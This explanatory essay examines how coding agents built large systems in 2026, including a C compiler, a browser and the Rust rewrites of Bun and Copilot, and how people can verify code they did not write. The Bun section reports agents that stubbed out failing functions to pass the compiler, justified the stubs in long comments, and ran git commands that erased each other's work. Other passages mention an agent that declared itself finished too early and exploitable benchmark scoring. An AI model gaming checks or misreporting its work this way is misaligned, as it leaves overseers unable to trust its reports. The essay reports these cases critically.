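# Software built by AI agents at scale, and how people can verify systems they did not build

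## What does it take to check software that someone else built?

Software begins as source code, text that programmers write in a language such as C or Python. A program called a compiler translates that text into compiled code, the instructions that a processor carries out. A trained person can read source code with some patience, but very few people ever read compiled code. A system's codebase is all of its source files, together with their tests, scripts and settings.

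Until recently people typed nearly all of this text, but coding agents now write a good deal of it. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model inside a loop. The model can read and write files, run commands and tests, look at the results and try again until it reaches a goal or a stopping condition. A team of agents is several such loops working on one codebase, usually with one agent or a person dividing up the tasks and merging the results.

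The stakes are highest for large infrastructure, the software that other software depends on. This includes compilers; operating systems, which share a machine's processor, memory and devices among programs; shared libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that thousands of other programs use; and live services such as payment systems, which run around the clock on real people's data. These systems vary greatly in size. SQLite, a database library in most phones and web browsers, had about 155,800 lines of C in its May 2023 version by its developers' count, excluding blank lines and comments. The kernel of the Linux operating system had 41.6 million lines at the start of November 2026, about 31.4 million of them actual code, according to the Phoronix count in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Much of that code supports particular hardware.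 Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* reported that the driver for AMD's graphics chips alone had nearly 6.4 million lines in a slightly earlier version. The big open-source compilers also have millions of lines, and companies seldom publish figures for their live services.

Reading 400 lines an hour, forty hours a week, is a fast pace for someone trying to understand the code. At that pace, a person would need about ten weeks to read SQLite. The Linux kernel would take them nearly 38 years without a holiday, and the code they had read would be out of date long before they finished, since developers merged 19,671 changes just between version 7.3 and that November count.

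### One small function

A much smaller program is enough to show what checking involves. A public library charges 25 cents for each day a book is late, up to ten dollars. A programmer, or an agent, writes this function in Python, with dates as day numbers and money in cents:

```
def late_fee(due, returned):
    days = returned - due
    return min(25 * days, 1000)
```

The library's rule is the specification, a statement of what the program must do. A specification can be written in words, as here, or in logic. It can omit anything its writer did not think of, and this one omits the days when the library was closed.

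A test runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The late fee for a book due on day 100 and returned on day 103 should be 75 cents, and the function returns 75. Tests can miss errors on inputs that nobody tries. For a book returned two days early, this function returns minus 50 cents, so the library would owe the borrower money.

The test oracle is whatever decides that 75 is the right answer. For the late fee, it is a person doing a sum. It can also be other software. SQLite's developers run 7.2 million queries on SQLite and several other database systems, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, and check that the answers match. An oracle can miss a fault if it is wrong in the same way as the program. If an agent counts the due date as the first late day and writes both the function and its tests that way, the function charges a dollar for three days, the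 test expects a dollar, and everything passes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes this kind of failure, in which code and tests agree with each other but not with the specification.

In code review, a person reads a change before the team accepts it. A careful reader might well catch the negative fee, because the missing case is visible in two lines of code. But they could miss a fault that depends on code outside the change, such as another part of the codebase passing in dates as hours instead of days.

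Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof that the program meets a specification on every input that the specification covers. For the late fee, the specification in logic might be that for all day numbers *d* (due) and *r* (returned),

fee(*d*, *r*) = min(25 × max(*r* − *d*, 0), 1000).

An attempt to prove this about the function above fails when *r* is smaller than *d*, which exposes the negative fee. Once the programmer fixes the function, the proof covers every pair of dates. But a proof can miss errors in the formula itself. For example, if the librarians never meant to charge for Sundays but the formula counts them, the proof will succeed even though borrowers pay too much.

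### Two different questions

The negative fee and the Sunday charge are both faults, but reading the rule more carefully would help fix only the first. Engineers have separate words for the two kinds of check. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as checking whether a team has built the system correctly, and validation as checking whether it has built the right system.

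Sion and April make the distinction more exact. They write *R* for what people require, *S* for the written specification, *W* for assumptions about the world in which the program will run, and *P* for the program. Development has succeeded when

*P* ⊨ *S* and *S* ∧ *W* ⊨ *R*.

The symbol ⊨ can be read as "guarantees". The program guarantees the specification, and the specification, in a world that behaves as assumed, guarantees what people wanted. Things can go wrong at four places along this chain, and the late fee has an example of each:

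| Gap | Lies between | In the late-fee example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | what people want and the specification | nobody wrote down that Sundays are free |
| Conformance | the specification and the program | an early return produces a negative fee |
| Evaluation | the tests the builder can see and the specification | a function that always returns 75 passes the one test above |
| Model | assumptions about the world and the world itself | staff scan Saturday's returns on Monday, and borrowers pay for two extra days |

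Checking a program against its specification closes only the conformance gap. Keeping some tests hidden from the builder deals with the evaluation gap. For the other two gaps, Sion and April rely on human approval beforehand and on what operators learn once the system is running.

Agents can help with the requirement gap to some extent. In Sion and April's experiment on three small services, an agent that had the specification but not the code raised at least one open question about the specification in 91 per cent of runs. On a document storage service, however, no agent in any experimental condition asked whether an administrator may read everyone's files. Someone also still has to know the answer to any good question an agent asks.

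### When checking is easier than building

A hard Sudoku can take an hour to fill in, but checking the finished grid takes a few minutes. The checker looks for repeated digits in each of the nine rows, columns and boxes, and makes sure the printed clues are still in place. They don't need to trust the solver or know how the solver found the answer. If checking software is also that much easier than building it, people could let agents build it and check the result themselves.

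The puzzle is easier to check than to solve because its rules are complete and fit in a sentence, and the whole answer is in view. Software often lacks one or both of these properties. A single late fee has both, but a late-fee function has to be right for every possible pair of dates, and someone who tries a hundred pairs has checked only those hundred. A proof that the function is right for every pair may take great effort to find, but a small program can check its steps mechanically. Without a proof, checking can easily take more work than building did. SQLite is an extreme case. Its developers keep 590 times as much test code as library code, some 92 million lines of tests. The researcher Manuel Rigger has nevertheless found many cases, most of them obscure, in which the library computed a wrong answer.

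SQLite's developers have a fairly clear idea of what a right answer is, but people checking a live service may not. Imagine that the library's online system is fifteen years old and charges nothing for the last week of December. This could be a bug, or it could be a Christmas amnesty that a head librarian promised in 2014 and never wrote down. The source code shows that the fee is zero, but not whether it should be. If agents write a replacement that charges for that week, comparing the two systems will reveal the difference. The person checking still can't mark either one wrong until somebody decides what the library wants. By then borrowers may have come to count on the free week, so the decision is about policy as much as software.

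Reviewers struggled to understand the reasons for code changes well before agents arrived. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird studied teams at Microsoft in 2012. The difficulty that came up most clearly in their interviews was understanding a change, particularly the reason for it. In their survey, 91 per cent of programmers agreed that unfamiliar files take longer to review. Reviewers often went to the author's desk to ask, but agent-written code may have no human author to ask. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' complaints that they have to reconstruct the intention behind agent-written code from the code itself, because no human author ever formed one.

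### Three jobs in one reading

Code review has always been more than a way to check code. It goes back to the inspections that Michael Fagan formalised in 1976, in which a group read code line by line in long meetings. The modern version is much lighter. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a study of review workflows for code from language models, describes it as an informal process in which one or more developers inspect a colleague's proposed change, each in their own time, before it joins the shared codebase.

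The official purpose of code review is to find faults, and 44 per cent of the 873 programmers who answered Bacchelli and Bird's survey gave this as their first reason for reviewing. But only 14 per cent of the 570 review comments the researchers sampled dealt with defects, and most of those concerned small logic errors such as a forgotten corner case. Twice as many were about readability, unused code and better coding habits. This kind of review would have a fair chance of catching the negative late fee, but Bacchelli and Bird warn against relying on it to find deep or subtle faults.

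Review's second job is to spread knowledge. A reviewer learns how a part of the system works, the author learns better ways of doing things, and the team finds out what is about to change. One manager at Microsoft valued review for training "backup developers" in areas that only one or two experts understood. All but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed named learning as a reason to review. The evidence for this benefit is mostly testimony like this. Only 12 of the 570 comments pointed an author to something to read, though the researchers had not expected such a social benefit to show up in written comments.

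Review also makes people accountable for code. In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) define accountability as the expectation of being held responsible for one's actions and having to explain them to others. They interviewed 16 software engineers, then watched four focus groups review code, first among themselves and then with a language model as the reviewer. Engineers felt personally accountable for the quality of their code while writing it, and the whole group took on that accountability once colleagues began to review it. Using a language model as the reviewer disrupted this shift, and the researchers concluded that "one cannot be accountable to an LLM". Four focus groups are a small basis for such a general claim, and teams may get used to these reviewers. But familiarity would not fully solve the problem. Review has long distributed responsibility within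 a team, and, as Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2025) observe in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, a tool cannot bear any.

### What speed does to the three jobs

By reading the code, a reviewer used to find faults, learn how it worked and become answerable for it, and nobody had to plan for the last two. This worked as long as people wrote code slowly enough for other people to read it. Dorner and colleagues surveyed 100 developers at five companies and found that the median respondent spent about three hours a week on review. At 400 lines an hour, that is 1,200 lines a week, and reading SQLite would take two and a half years. In the survey, 47 per cent expected to spend more time on review in five years, and 23 per cent expected to spend less. More hours would help, but a team cannot add hours of attention the way it can add agents.

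Agarwal and colleagues theorize, based on practitioners' blog posts and forum threads, that reviewers skim as the amount of code to review grows, and that polished code makes skimming feel safe. In this theory, reviewers who skim find fewer faults and also stop building an understanding of the system, which leaves them less able to review the next change. The researchers present these ideas as claims for others to test.

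A team in this position can pass the search for faults to something faster, such as automated tests, other agents or proofs, which may well do it better than a tired reader. But this leaves the other two jobs undone, because they depended on a person reading the code.

Monperrus disagrees, and argues that agents can now meet every goal of review at lower cost. In this argument, mandatory human review of agent-written code is already a formality, in which people approve changes because they look right and the tests pass, and agents can spread knowledge by writing explanations and summaries of each change. The complaint about rubber-stamping is persuasive, but the case for replacing the other two jobs of review is weaker, partly because of Monperrus's own concessions. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility,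 and acknowledges a real risk of losing the informal conversations in which teams share unwritten knowledge. Written explanations are also of limited use until somebody reads and absorbs them, which takes the same scarce attention as before.

Others would split up the jobs that code review does and leave people only the ones that need them. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang (2025), a developer of the machine-learning library PyTorch, wants programmers to fix mechanical faults with their agents before a colleague reviews the code. Review between people would then serve mainly to keep the team agreed on what the system should do. For example, agents tend to add needless error handling. A reviewer could have an agent quickly remove it, but comments because the author thought it was acceptable and the two of them need to agree on why it isn't.

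In Sion and April's alternative, a person approves a list of what the builder must demonstrate before release, and later judges the evidence. The list grows with the number of requirements and risks, so it stays readable however long the code becomes. Whoever signs the release is clearly accountable for it. But that person may never have opened the file that contains the late-fee function. When a borrower calls about a strange charge, the signer will then have a report to consult but no memory of the code.

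## How large are the systems that AI agents have built so far?

Several companies published accounts in 2026 of large systems that coding agents wrote almost entirely. The largest system has 1.6 million lines, about ten times as many as SQLite and a twentieth of the actual code in the Linux kernel. Most of these accounts come from people who ran the projects and work for companies that sell coding agents. They are fairly open about faults, but the companies chose which projects to write about and have little reason to publicize expensive failures.

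### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how sixteen copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and the model's fees came to just under $20,000. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, meant the project as a stress test. The agents had no internet access and wrote in Rust, a language whose own compiler rejects many common memory errors.

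The code lived in a shared repository run by git, a program that stores code along with a record of every change. Each agent had its own copy of the repository in an isolated environment, and went round the same loop:

1. The agent chose a task and claimed it by adding a small text file to a shared folder, with a name such as "parse_if_statement". If two agents claimed the same task, git accepted only the first claim and the other agent had to choose again.
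2. It wrote the code and ran tests.
3. It fetched whatever the other agents had changed in the meantime, merged those changes with its own, sent the result to the shared repository and deleted its claim.
4. The session ended, and a new one began with no memory of the last.

Merging often produced conflicts because two agents had changed the same code in different ways, but the agents could usually resolve them. No agent was in charge, so each one generally took the next most obvious problem and left notes in the repository about progress and failed attempts for later sessions to read. Carlini gave a few agents standing jobs. One looked for duplicate code, because language models often write a function that the codebase already has, and another criticised the overall design.

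This loose arrangement worked because other people had already written good test suites for C compilers. These suites contain many small C programs, each with a known correct result, so each failing test can serve as a task for one agent. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the surrounding tools. Carlini warns that the check on the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, or they will solve the wrong problem. To suit the agents, the test program printed only a few lines at a time, because long output takes up context the model needs for other information. It also had a quick mode that ran a random 1 or 10 per cent of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours running all of them.

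Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program, such as SQLite. They got stuck on the Linux kernel because compiling it was a single task. All sixteen agents hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have.

Carlini used GCC, a long-established free C compiler, to help the agents make progress again. A script chose most of the kernel's files at random and compiled them with GCC, and compiled the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again to narrow down where the fault was. Agents could then work on different faults in different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler had compiled both files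 in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took a further round of narrowing.

The finished compiler builds a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, and it also compiles the PostgreSQL database and the game Doom. It still needs GCC to compile the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, because that code has to fit in 32 kilobytes and the agents' compiler produced more than 60. The agents' assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. The new compiler also produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

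Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but often failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. These were the limits of a model from early 2026, and models had been improving quickly. The previous version, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real program.

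### A browser that "kind of works"

In January 2026 the coding company Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser. According to the company's own account, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files.

Cursor first let agents coordinate as equals through a shared file, which resembles Carlini's system of claims. This caused bottlenecks and made the agents avoid risks, according to Plushcap's summary of the post. Cursor then organised the agents into a hierarchy. Planners and sub-planners broke the project into tasks, workers completed those tasks without considering the whole project, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished, according to Willison's commentary of the same title. A single agent had failed because the job was too large for it, according to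 Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, which summarises a later post from Cursor.

Carlini managed without planners, perhaps just because sixteen agents are easier to coordinate than hundreds. But the compiler tests also divided the job into small pieces with a clear order of difficulty, which is part of what a planner does.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, remarked that nobody would be talking about a half-working browser if human engineers had built it. Willison reported that the browser displayed the Google homepage mostly correctly, but the buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus icon floated near one of them, and the tab's name was garbled. The browser is remarkable for a week's work, but it is still far from something anyone could use for banking.

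It is hard to tell from the number of lines how well Cursor's browser works. A much better measure would be its score on the conformance suites that test whether a browser follows the web's published standards. Willison, who had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, called these suites the "cheat code" that would make it possible. Cursor's other experiments include an imitation of Excel with 1.6 million lines, the largest system in this section, and a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million. Cursor lists their sizes and the number of changes the agents made, but these figures don't show much about how well either system works.

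### A product with no human-written code

OpenAI used agents to build a new product, with no older version to copy. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team started from an empty repository in late August 2025 and made a rule that no person would write any code. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. Three engineers, later seven, directed OpenAI's Codex agents, which merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase that others can examine before they are merged). Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but did not test this.

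The engineers described tasks, and agents did the work and reviewed each other's changes until all the reviewing agents approved. People could choose to review a change, but the team handed nearly all reviewing to agents.

The team had no existing program to compare the application against, so it had to build its own checks. An agent could start a private copy of the application, click through it, take screenshots and read its logs. An engineer could then set a measurable goal, such as a start-up time under 800 milliseconds, and leave the agent to work towards it. Automatic rules rejected code that broke the intended structure, in which each part of the application may depend only on certain others. Checks like these can show that the application runs fast enough and follows that structure, but not that it does what its users need. Engineers still had to test the product themselves, and their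 capacity to do so became the bottleneck.

The agents also copied whatever patterns they found in the repository, including poor ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". When that became too much, they wrote down their preferences as rules and had other agents regularly check for violations. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the design of such a system will remain over years.

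OpenAI has since used the approach to build a commercial product, the advertising system for ChatGPT. InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026) reports on a November 2026 conference talk in which OpenAI's Brian Yang described how Codex agents had built the system, again with no human-written code. The team used several layers of tests, confined the agents to restricted environments and reviewed pull requests in batches. Yang said the problems still included slop and unsafe actions by agents.

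### Bun in eleven days

Other teams have had agents rewrite programs that people had built. One is Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. Bun had many bugs of both kinds. Rust would prevent a large share of them, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner had early access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and decided to spend a week testing whether agents could do the translation.

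Sumner spent about three hours talking with the model about how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and the model wrote up the answers as a guide. Agents then worked out and recorded how long the program needs to keep each piece of stored data. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

About two minutes in, the agents began to interfere with each other, as different agents ran git commands that set aside, restored or erased unfinished work. Sumner banned these commands and divided the agents among four copies of the repository, sixteen to each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two reviewing agents checked each change for faults before it went in. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation itself took two days.

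None of the translated code worked yet. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and Sumner used the list as a queue of tasks for 64 agents. The agents were told to get the code to compile, and some removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, then wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both behaviors stopped within a few hours.

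The agents then worked through Bun's own tests, which were in TypeScript and so could run against the new version without changes. On one version of Linux, Bun had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May, eleven days after the start, every test passed on all six supported platforms. Sumner made sure that the tests were really running and merged the new version. The agents had used about $165,000 worth of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge.

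Sumner spent most of the eleven days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong, and also read a lot of the new code next to the old. This was easier than reading unfamiliar code, because the port follows the original closely enough that anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust.

By July the team knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced and the tests had missed, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case the Zig code did necessary work inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. The agents used a kind of Rust assertion that the compiler leaves out of release versions, so those versions skipped both the check and the work. The developers' test builds kept the assertion and worked correctly.

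About 4 per cent of the Rust code is inside blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler provides only some of its usual protection against memory errors. Sumner expects this share to fall, but never to zero because Bun relies on C and C++ libraries.

The new version is nevertheless better in ways that users can measure. It fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. In one test, a program that bundled the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 megabytes of memory with the old Bun and 609 with the new one. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". When Sumner wrote in July, other users could get it only as a preview release.

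### One engineer and $120,000?

GitHub took a slower approach to rewriting the Copilot runtime, the program that manages sessions, tools and model calls for its Copilot coding agents. Several other products depend on it, including the code editor VS Code. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) reports that the new version has 800,000 lines of Rust. Agents translated it from TypeScript over about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

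Sumner had rewritten Bun all at once, because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub's team accepted the need for temporary code and replaced one component at a time, in 128 pull requests, while Rust and TypeScript parts ran side by side. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the changes. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub shipped 135 releases during the rewrite.

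GitHub advertised the Rust port of its Copilot runtime as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", and headlines added that the tokens cost $120,000. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense and admits using the same headline for a video. Stephen Toub drove the port, but teammates reviewed it and built the connections that let other software use the new runtime. Toub described the project more carefully than the advertisement did, as "completed primarily by a single developer" while the rest of the team went on extending the runtime (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). He estimates that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents.

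The $120,000 covers the agents' work, but not Toub's time, which Toub estimates at roughly three weeks, or the hours that colleagues spent on reviews and connections. It also excludes the old runtime, which gave the agents a complete working example. Toub is a Distinguished Engineer, one of Microsoft's most senior technical ranks, so a company that budgets for one ordinary engineer and the same number of tokens may well get a worse result.

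Three weeks is also too short for Toub to have read all the new code. At 400 lines an hour, he would have read 48,000 lines in 120 working hours, or 6 per cent of the total, even if he had done nothing else. Jovanović writes in a heading that no human read all 800,000 lines. The pull requests must also have been very large, since each accounts for more than 6,000 lines of the final code on average.

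Microsoft has since reported a similar project, in which its developers moved the runtime of another AI product from Python to Rust while the product was live (Jaloza, 2026, *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*).

### What the agents had to work from

| Project | Lines of code | Time | Ready-made standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 | 2 weeks | public test suites, and GCC for comparison |
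| Cursor's browser | over 1 million | about a week | published web standards and their test suites |
| OpenAI's internal product | about 1 million | 5 months | none |
| Bun | about 780,000 | 11 days | the Zig version and its tests |
| Copilot runtime | over 800,000 | 14.5 weeks | the TypeScript version and its tests |

Line counts are a poor guide to how much these systems do. Bun grew from about 535,000 lines to 780,000 when it was translated into another programming language, though its features stayed nearly the same. Agents also tend to write the same function twice, so a million lines of their code may do less than a million lines written by careful programmers.

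The last column is more informative. In four of the five projects, somebody else had already settled what the program should do, often in a form that a computer could check. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing application serves as a specification, whereas people usually work out what a new product should do by trial and error. The time taken is consistent with this. Sumner's agents added about a million lines in eleven days, directed by one engineer, while OpenAI's took five months to reach the same size with three to seven engineers. Sumner's newer model explains some of the difference, but OpenAI's engineers also had to decide what they wanted from their product, which a newer model could not have done for them.

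The fees for the agents varied much less, at about 20 cents per line of code for the C compiler, 21 cents for Bun and 15 cents for the Copilot runtime.

A ready-made standard helps most when the agents have to meet it exactly; Cursor's browser shows that having one isn't enough. In a smaller project that Willison reported in February 2026, a developer of the independent browser Ladybird used agents to translate part of its JavaScript engine into Rust. The new code had to produce byte-for-byte the same output as the old. The developer chose what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. They produced 25,000 lines in two weeks, which was slower than Bun's pace but months faster than working by hand.

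### The old advice against rewriting

Programmers have long warned each other not to rewrite working software. The best-known warning is Joel Spolsky's April 2000 essay *Things You Should Never Do*. The browser company Netscape had thrown out its code and started again, and Spolsky called this "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make".

Spolsky argues against rewrites partly because they can take years, during which the company can't improve its product while competitors improve theirs. More fundamentally, he argues that old code contains knowledge. A strange-looking line may be there because the program once crashed on a customer's computer and somebody spent days finding out why. A team that starts over loses that fix, and its users run into the same fault again. Spolsky thinks programmers underestimate this loss because code is harder to read than to write,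 so they mistake old fixes for mess.

Agents have greatly weakened the argument that rewriting software takes too long. Bun's rewrite took less than two weeks, and GitHub kept shipping releases throughout its rewrite. Engineer's Codex gives other examples, including the social network X, which rebuilt its web application in under six months with help from agents. It concludes that the economics of software have fundamentally changed. That seems right for a company with a good test suite and a clear reason to change languages.

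The argument about knowledge has held up better, and the recent successes hardly test it. Netscape started from scratch, but Bun's agents translated the old code file by file, so they carried over most of its fixes whether or not anyone remembered the reasons for them. Some were still lost. For example, the old Bun ignored a single stray byte at the end of a certain kind of text file. Nobody had told the agents that this mattered, and the new version crashed on such files until the team restored the old behaviour. Engineer's Codex concedes that agents miss this kind of hidden behaviour.

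A team that had agents rebuild a program from a written description would probably lose far more, since few descriptions mention details like stray bytes or a library's unwritten promise of a free week in December. Agents can now write a line of code for about 20 cents, but Spolsky's complaint that reading code is the hard part still applies, because people read no faster than they did in 2000.

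## Could agents rebuild the software that critical infrastructure runs on?

Power grids, banks, hospitals and telephone networks run on software that people have added to for decades. None of the projects above replaced such a system, so any answer has to be an estimate. The answer depends on how large a program agents can reproduce, how closely the copy matches the original, and the cost of writing and checking the new code. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, provide some evidence on size and accuracy, and the reported projects provide figures for the cost of writing. The cost of checking is the least certain figure and has the largest effect on the total cost.

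### Rebuilding a program without its source

Spolsky's warning about lost knowledge applies most strongly when the builders can't see the old code. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this position. The researchers, most of them at Meta, collected 200 open-source programs, from small utilities to SQLite, the PHP language and the video tool FFmpeg. The median program has 8,635 lines of code and the largest has 2.7 million. An agent gets the user documentation and the compiled program, which it can run but not read. It then writes its own version in any language, without internet access.

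If the library's late-fee program were one of the tasks, an agent would run it with various dates and work out the rule from the fees it printed. The agent would discover the free week in December only if it happened to try a date in that week.

The scoring uses tests that the builder never sees. Another agent wrote them in advance by running the original program on many inputs and recording what it did. The median number of tests per program is 770. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test. In May 2026 none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tried solved a single task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 per cent of the tests on 3 per cent of the tasks. But each run could last at most six hours, and Opus 4.7 used less than $4 of computing per task on average, which is very little for software that people had typically worked on for about eight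 years.

Scores had risen a lot by August, when *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) listed the best public result for each program. For 176 of the 200 programs, the median best result was 89 per cent of tests passed, and two programs had reached 100 per cent. The best results on hard programs were still low, at 18 per cent for PHP and 8 per cent for FFmpeg.

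Luan works for Factory, a company that sells coding agents, and had its agents attempt 24 of the hardest tasks. One was GDAL, which much of the world's mapping software relies on and whose commands draw on roughly 600,000 lines of code. A single agent wrote 17,000 lines and passed 36 per cent of the hidden tests, then stopped with time and budget left because it had decided it was finished. Factory then used three copies of the same model. One studied the original program and wrote its own tests before building began, one built the new program without seeing those tests, and one relayed descriptions of what was missing. Together they wrote 115,000 lines and passed 90 per cent of the hidden tests.

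The same arrangement raised the score for the database DuckDB from 34 to 80 per cent, though the best result on FFmpeg was still only 40 per cent. Factory ran each experiment once and let the teams work much longer than the single agents. With Claude Fable 5, for example, the typical time rose from 8.5 hours to 96. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra work rather than better organisation. Either way, the early scores understated what agents could do, because some agents had stopped too soon.

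ProgramBench has several known weaknesses. Yang and colleagues point out that a program that passes 95 per cent of the tests doesn't necessarily do 95 per cent of what the original does. The tests for PHP run only about 62 per cent of its lines of code, although the PHP developers' own tests run only 65 per cent. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes an audit that found duplicated tests, which award credit several times for the same behaviour, as well as faulty set-ups and ways to exploit the scoring. Vetto also builds tasks of this kind, and has released 50 as an improvement.

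The models may also have rebuilt some programs from memory, since all 200 are public and the models probably saw the source code of many of them in training. Yang and colleagues tried to make copying harder by requiring a different programming language from the original's. Scores fell for the two Claude Opus models but rose for all three GPT models, so the results are weak evidence of how much the models relied on memory. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* that copying is also hard to detect by comparing text, because models can reproduce the logic of code from their training in quite different words.

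The scoring also ignores how the new code is structured. Models tended to put everything in one file with long functions, while the human-written versions had a median of 50 files. Users of a small tool may never notice the difference, but anyone maintaining a bank's software for the next twenty years would.

### How large a program can one agent copy?

The research group Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built a similar benchmark with fewer programs and much larger budgets. In this benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an agent has to reproduce one of 25 programs so that its output matches the original's on every test. The agent can see some of the tests while it works, but on average 34 per cent stay hidden. One run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

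The program gotree, which biologists use to work with evolutionary trees, has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, or 1.6 cents per original line. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The copy failed one test out of 2,001, for a little-used command that edits dates, so it didn't count as a success under the benchmark's strict rule.

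When the benchmark came out, Opus 4.7 solved 56 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 44 per cent, according to The Decoder. Models that failed a task usually still passed at least 90 per cent of the tests. In July, Clark (2026) quoted a finding from the benchmark's paper that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run above 99 per cent. Counting the best run favours the models, but it is a fair measure for a team whose tests can distinguish the perfect copy from the failures.

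Accounts of the largest programs differ. The Decoder reports that every model failed to rebuild them, while Clark quotes the paper as saying that models rebuilt large programs successfully. The program sizes are also hard to interpret. Clark lists one program at 87,000 lines that only selects and reorders the columns of a table, so much of that code presumably does something else. Opus 4.7's version of gotree is therefore a safer guide to what one agent could do in spring 2026 than the largest line counts on Clark's list.

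The programs in MirrorCode are public too. Epoch AI tested for signs that models had memorised them. It found no such signs for some programs that models rebuilt, and found signs for some that models failed to rebuild. This suggests that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

Both benchmarks withhold the original source code, which makes them harder in one important way than a normal infrastructure rewrite. A company replacing its own software can usually give agents the old source, as Sumner did with Bun. The benchmarks are much easier in other ways, because their programs run from a command line, take an input, produce an output and stop. A payment system has to serve thousands of people at once, recover when a machine fails halfway through a transfer, and read records that an earlier version wrote in 1998. Comparing the output of two short runs would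 test little of this.

### Work without a program to copy

Replacing infrastructure software also involves tasks that have no finished example to work from, such as connecting the new system to others and updating it when the law changes. Agents are less reliable at these tasks.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes to existing software by whether the project's maintainers would accept them. In the comparison Anthropic published in November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1 per cent.

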